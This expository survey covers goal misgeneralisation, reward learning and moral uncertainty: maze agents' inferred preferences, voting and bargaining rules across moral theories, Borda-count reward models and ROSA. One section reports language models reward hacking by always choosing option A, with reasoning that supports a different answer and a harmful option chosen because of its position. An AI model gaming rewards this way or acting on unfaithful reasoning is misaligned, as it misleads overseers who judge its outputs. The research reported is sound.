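*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. The lemma doesn't specify which goal to expect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated this question with 108 agents that learned to find objects of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. Some trained on a single object and others on two in succession. The researchers then offered each agent a choice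 between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

Nothing in training determined these choices, but they were surprisingly consistent. The researchers fitted a score to each object, assuming noisily rational choice as in the Bradley-Terry model. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so which feature is easier seems to depend on details of the task.

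Agents also continued to value features of their first object after training on a second one. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more and put little value on the new feature. For example, an agent that learned to find red crosses and then red rings would tend to value red a lot and rings less. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history. Designers could use a similar model for larger systems to decide which rival goals to test for, but so far Brown and Young's model applies only to these mazes.

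Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always in position A. The rewards were all correct, but a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

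On 135 new questions with shuffled answers, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When trained on shuffled answers instead, the same model got about 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone doesn't prevent such a drop.

Some models still worked out the right answer but chose A. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, an AI judge found that the reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option in 66% of cases. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. The model's reasoning and its chosen answer reflected different goals, as the policy and critic did in CoinRun, and the score on the final answer couldn't reveal this.

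The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 exam questions about biology, logic and other topics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 72–80% of the time, up from 24–32%. The researchers also gave it a single prompt with a harmful option and an honest one. It picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was in position A and never when it was in position B, so position rather than content drove its choice on this prompt.

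Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers, which provided the evidence that the original training had lacked. Some models recovered almost completely. But in two of its three training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions.

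## Acting when several objectives remain in dispute

Moving the coin can show an agent which of two goals its designers meant, but evidence can't settle every dispute about goals. People who agree on every fact about a case can still disagree about what someone should do, and a robot that works among them has to act anyway. In philosophy, moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral theory is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes a method that turns each theory into a reward function and gives it a credence, the probability that it is right. The designer sets the credences, perhaps from a survey, and the agent can't learn anything that would change them.

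### Why averaging needs a common scale

By Ramachandran and Amir's result, an agent with nothing left to learn could maximise the average of the reward functions, weighted by credence. But, as with coffee and tea, the average depends on the scale of each reward function. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in a theory that scores act X at +1 and act Y at −1, and credence 0.4 in a theory that scores X at −100 and Y at +100. Then

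average for X = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−100) = −39.4

and the average for Y is +39.4, so the less probable theory wins easily. If someone divides the second theory's scores by 100, so that both theories have the same spread, X averages 0.2 and Y −0.2, and the verdict reverses. Yet the division changes nothing about what the second theory recommends, even for gambles.

The first verdict was right if the large numbers mean that far more is at stake under the second theory, but it was an accident if they only reflect a choice of units. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that some theories have no common unit. Utilitarianism, for instance, judges acts by the total well-being they lead to, while deontology judges them by whether they break moral rules. They accept that a common scale may exist but be hard to find, in which case researchers could try to infer it from experts' judgements.

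### Trolley problems in a gridworld

Ecoffet and Lehman tested their ideas on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, where X varies from 1 to 10. The agent can reach a switch that diverts it onto a track with one person. The utilitarian reward counts everyone harmed, and the deontological reward counts only harm that the agent causes.

| Act | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
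|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

With five people on the track, an agent that averages these rewards diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. If the designer writes the deontological −1 as −10, which expresses the same preference, the threshold rises to 71%.

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its units. In their first rule, Nash voting, each theory has a separately trained program. Every program gets the same budget of votes per episode and casts them for or against the available acts. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its theory's credence and takes the act with the highest total. In a single trolley problem, both programs learned to use all their votes, so the theory with the higher credence won whether two people or ten were on the track. When an episode contained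 two trolley problems in a row, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people then affected which act the agent chose.

Nash voting also fails to find compromises. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 under utilitarianism, −4 under deontology), divert it towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−X and 0). When X is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under both theories, but apart from minor glitches, the agent always pushed the man or did nothing.

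The second rule, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics because it calculates the votes directly:

vote for an act = credence × (Q(act) − average Q) / σ

Q is the total future reward under one theory if the agent takes the act, and the average runs over the available acts. σ² is the variance of Q across the acts, averaged over all the situations the agent meets. Averaging over situations lets the stakes affect the decision. If the agent rescaled each two-way choice separately, both theories would always have the same spread and the agent would always follow the theory with the higher credence, as it did when the scores of ±100 became ±1.

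If each episode is a single choice and all values of X from 1 to 10 are equally likely, an agent using variance voting diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 84% for two people, 57% for five and 37% for ten. Replacing −1 with −10 does not change these thresholds. In the version with the large man and five people on the track, the agent picks the compromise for any credence between about 31% and 80%.

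Each theory's Q-values have to reflect what the agent will actually do next. In one gridworld, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to get past the guard. Lying saves nobody unless the agent then pushes the man. If the utilitarian Q-values are calculated as though utilitarianism will decide every later step, the value of lying will be too high whenever deontology would block the push. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore calculate each theory's Q-values for the policy that the theories share.

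Variance voting can also change its decision when the agent gains an option it would never choose. Suppose the agent can press a doomsday button, which is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The button widens the spread of utilitarian values much more than that of deontological values, so utilitarian preferences about everything else count for less. In the simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from five people rises from 57% to 89%. Nash voting was unaffected. Arrow's impossibility theorem suggests that some such flaw is unavoidable, because no deterministic voting rule other than a dictatorship can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options.

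A lottery that picks one theory at random, each with probability equal to its credence, has neither flaw, but it can never choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. Redrawing at every step is also dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet forever, the agent has a 63% chance of shutting it down within 1,000 steps.

These experiments involved two theories in tiny worlds, with one training run per variant, and Nash voting was often unstable. They illustrate the logic of the rules well but provide little evidence about how the rules would work in a realistic setting.

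Other ways of rescaling have similar problems. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* examines five and finds none that is clearly best. Equalising the variance, for example, makes the verdict depend on how the options are listed. Suppose there are three options, P, Q and R. One theory gives 1 to P and 0 to the rest, and another gives 1 to Q and 0 to the rest. With credences of 52% in the first theory and 48% in the second, P wins. If P is listed twice, the first theory's variance grows and the second's shrinks, so rescaling gives the second theory more weight and Q wins.

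The simplest method sets each theory's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. It passes this test and has the best formal properties of the five, but a doomsday button would still distort it, because doomsday would become the 0 for both theories. Another option compares a theory's best policy with a random one, but *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out that "random policy" is not well defined.

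### Average or logarithm

Armstrong proposes a different way to combine rewards. For the AI trained on videos of happy people, he suggests maximising log R1 + log R2, where R1 rewards making people happy and R2 rewards making such videos. He calls this a conservative mix. The AI would make a lot of people happy as well as making a lot of videos.

To compare this with averaging, suppose the agent has one unit of resources. It gives a share x to a goal that pays 1 per unit and the rest to a goal that pays 1.1. With equal weights, the average is

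½ × x + ½ × 1.1 × (1 − x) = 0.55 − 0.05x

which is highest at x = 0, so the second goal gets everything. The logarithmic mix is

log x + log(1.1 × (1 − x)) = log x + log(1 − x) + log 1.1

The slope of the logarithmic mix is 1/x − 1/(1 − x), which is zero at x = ½, so each goal gets half. The logarithm turns the factor 1.1 into an added constant, which can't affect the choice, and it would do the same to a factor of 1,000. The goals therefore don't need a common scale.

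The logarithmic mix depends instead on where each reward's zero point is set. Adding 1 to the first reward changes neither the preferences it represents nor the result of averaging. But the logarithmic mix becomes log(1 + x) + log(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0, so the second goal now gets everything, as it does under averaging. Adding 0.5 gives the first goal a quarter. Worst-case planning in Lavaland had the same weakness. The logarithm also requires positive rewards, and any plan that leaves one goal at zero scores minus infinity, however well it serves the others.

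The allocation also depends on which goals are listed. If someone adds a third goal, such as producing as many smiley faces as possible, it gets a third of the resources, however implausible it is. Listing the first goal twice instead gives it two thirds. Multiplying each logarithm by the credence in that goal fixes both problems. Each goal then gets a share equal to its credence, and duplicates split the credence of the goal they repeat, although a goal missing from the list still gets nothing.

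Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, starts from the same division, imagining agents that represent the moral theories, receive a person's resources in proportion to credence and then bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a standard solution from bargaining theory that combines the theories logarithmically, measuring each from what it would get if bargaining failed. They leave open whether this is better than averaging suitably rescaled theories.

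Averaging can also reject an obvious compromise. Suppose plan A scores 10 under one theory and 1 under another, plan B scores 1 and 10, and plan C scores 5 under both. Whatever the credences, either A or B averages at least 5.5, so an agent that averages never picks C. An agent that uses the logarithmic mix with equal weights does pick C, because 5 × 5 is more than 10 × 1. If C scored 6 under both theories, the averaging agent would pick it, but only if its credence in each theory were between 44% and 56%. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, consider this treatment of compromises a strong reason to look for alternatives to averaging.

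Armstrong has also defended the extreme choices that result from averaging. Suppose a robot should stand on the left square according to one hypothesis, with probability 50.1%, and on the right square according to the other. Going back and forth wastes turns on the square in between. Before anyone knows which hypothesis will be more probable, both goals have a higher expected reward if the robot will serve only the more probable one. If some other square gave a reward of 0.7 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other, a robot that averages would choose it, because its expected reward of about 0.6 is more than the left square's 0.501. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that averaged two rewards could often collect both.

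Armstrong thinks extreme choices seem wrong mainly because most things people value have diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. A designer who knows how quickly the returns diminish can build this into each reward function and then average them. The logarithmic mix does this by assuming that every doubling of a reward is equally valuable. That is a reasonable guess for some goals, but it doesn't replace finding out how quickly their returns actually diminish.

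### When the disagreement is between people

Several objectives can also remain in dispute because the evidence came from several people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the answer.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so a Bradley-Terry model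 scores the answer that includes it log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 lower, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

The comparisons don't show how strongly anyone feels. If the low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right, but every answer would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such data to rank options by their average value.

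They also work out what standard preference learning does instead. It ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule that awards points for every candidate ranked lower. Here the Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer. This follows from the way training fits the scores. At the best fit, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large, every answer a satisfies

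sum over b of predicted P(a beats b) = sum over b of the share of people who prefer a to b

An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each rival, so its total on the left is higher. Its total on the right, which is proportional to its Borda count, must then be higher too. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

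| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would win, so the Borda count has the same weakness as variance voting. People can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretend that B is their last choice, the totals become 120% for A, 80% for B and 100% for C, so A wins.

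The Borda count limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extreme preferences full weight could be dangerous.

One remedy starts by detecting the disagreement. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores, meant to show how its value varies with the hidden context. More data does not necessarily narrow this range. In one test, half of the comparisons in the dataset were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and the model was not told which were which. One version of the model attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness data alone, 23% when trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 47% when trained on both.

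Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In one test, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model, which estimates a range of scores for each answer, did so for 13% when it judged answers by the low end of that range. It was almost as good as the standard model at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts (66% against 68%).

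This caution suits jailbreaks, where designers know which objective should take priority. In the Pell Grant case, the cautious choice again depends on which option is scored as 0 for everyone. If leaving the information out scores 0, the worst result of including it is −1, so a cautious chatbot leaves it out. If including it scores 0, the worst result of leaving it out is −10, so the chatbot includes it.

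Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that one true reward holds for everybody and that people disagree because they differ in how reliably they choose by it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, they multiply the reward gap between two answers by a number s that depends on the rater's background. This number is large for experts and negative for people who tend to choose the worse answer. The method yields a confidence interval for each reward, and a chatbot can choose the answer whose reward has the highest lower bound.

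This works well if some raters are careless and others attentive. But if low-income students differ from other raters only about grants, the model has to treat their answers about grants as errors. More data would then narrow the confidence interval around a reward that leaves out their preferences about grants. Comparisons alone can't show whether a minority is mistaken or wants something else, the same ambiguity as between what Nora wants and the mistakes she makes.

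### Keeping several answers available

Some agents don't have to commit to one objective, because they can offer several outputs and let someone choose. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train language models for this with a method called ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions). In its main version, the model writes n answers, the program draws a reward function R from the list of hypotheses, and only the best answer counts:

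score = average over R and over sets of n answers of [highest R among the n answers]

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, each gives 1 to a different answer, and the model gets two tries (n = 2). A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. A model that gives each answer half the time scores 0.75, because that is the probability that its two tries include a good answer under either hypothesis. The best policy is therefore a mixture, whereas a single answer can always maximise an average reward. With credences of 60% and 40%, the best mixture is also 60 to 40. With n = 5 it is about 53 to 47, since five tries are likely to include both answers even when the mixture is close to even.

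ROSA can also learn when the average reward provides no training signal. In one test, a small model generated numbers under two exactly opposite reward functions. The rewards cancelled out on average, so standard training made no progress, while ROSA learned to satisfy each function about half the time. In another test, eight judges marked a language model's answers to mathematics problems, but only six, three or one of them had the right solution. ROSA performed better than standard training and two pessimistic ways of combining the marks.

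ROSA leaves the dispute open until a user or a checking program can pick from the answers. A robot at a railway switch can't offer a selection, and when an agent gets only one try, mixing is a disadvantage. With credences of 60% and 40% in two answers, choosing between them in those proportions is right 52% of the time, while always choosing the more probable one is right 60% of the time.

### Whether there is a right answer

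Assigning credences to theories makes most sense if one of them is right. Armstrong doubts that one always is, and asks what the right extrapolation of "liberty" would be. He imagines someone engineering a race of humanlike beings who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Letting people do as they wish and keeping them free from slavery normally go together, but here they conflict, and past use of the word doesn't settle which one it meant. He thinks people can develop values for such cases, but that this takes work. As with Nora, the result depends on the starting assumptions, and he sees no principled way to choose among them.

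The opposite view is that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so philosophers might still find out what liberty requires. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine the challenge that if natural selection shaped people's values for survival and reproduction, those values may be a poor guide to moral truth, much as a belief is unreliable if a pill caused it. Some philosophers conclude that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's attitudes. Others reject the challenge because it would undermine too many other beliefs. Dale and Saad don't try to settle the question, but they argue that an AI could change its values after reading such an argument, whether or not the argument is sound.

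The agent's best course depends on whether one extension of liberty is right. If one is, more thought could reveal it, so the agent has a reason to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. If none is, the agent's credences only set how much influence each extension has on its decisions, and choosing them is a question of fairness that evidence cannot resolve.

### Asking, bargaining and doing nothing

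The agent's simplest option is to ask someone. This takes time, and people may not have an opinion about a case they have never considered. If the concept has no single correct extension, their answer partly creates one, so whom the agent asks and how it phrases the question matter a great deal. The child with two parents could exploit this by choosing which parent to ask and how to word the question.

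A compromise avoids handing the decision to one person or theory, but it requires somebody to choose a scale or a zero point. It can also produce something no one wants, such as half a bridge when some people wanted a bridge and others wanted an open river.

Newberry and Ord propose negotiating the terms of the compromise. In their moral parliament, an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Even a majority then has a reason to offer concessions, because it believes every vote for an option it strongly opposes makes that option more likely to win. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an option with hardly any support can't win by luck.

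Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates does too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. If she followed her most probable theory, she would choose the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The dish most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams, at 50%. They think her parliament would settle on lentil curry, since no delegate objects to it strongly.

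That result is an informed guess, because the bargaining isn't specified in enough detail to calculate it. A parliament can also contradict itself. If three equal groups rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting on each issue separately can also produce a series of decisions that is worse than another series according to every theory, because groups can't trade concessions on issues they care little about for ones they care about a lot. Deciding everything at once would solve this but is far too complicated in practice. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would have a further difficulty if its delegates were programs that learn from experience, as in Nash voting, because they would presumably learn that the lottery never takes place.

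Dale and Saad suggest a parliament whose members are different AI systems. It acts only if most or all of them agree and otherwise does nothing. They hope that an argument that misleads one member will not mislead all the others, and that people can later correct a failure to act. As a first test, they propose giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral outlooks and asking them to vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. They report no results. Copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, as reward models with shared pretraining did.

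Requiring agreement also blocks good decisions. If each member independently approves a good proposal 90% of the time, three members approve it unanimously 73% of the time and ten members only 35% of the time. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach is a poor fit for situations such as highway driving, where waiting is dangerous. Doing nothing can also favor one theory. In the trolley problem, deontology recommends inaction, so an agent that does nothing whenever the theories disagree will always follow deontology, even if its credence in deontology is only 1%.
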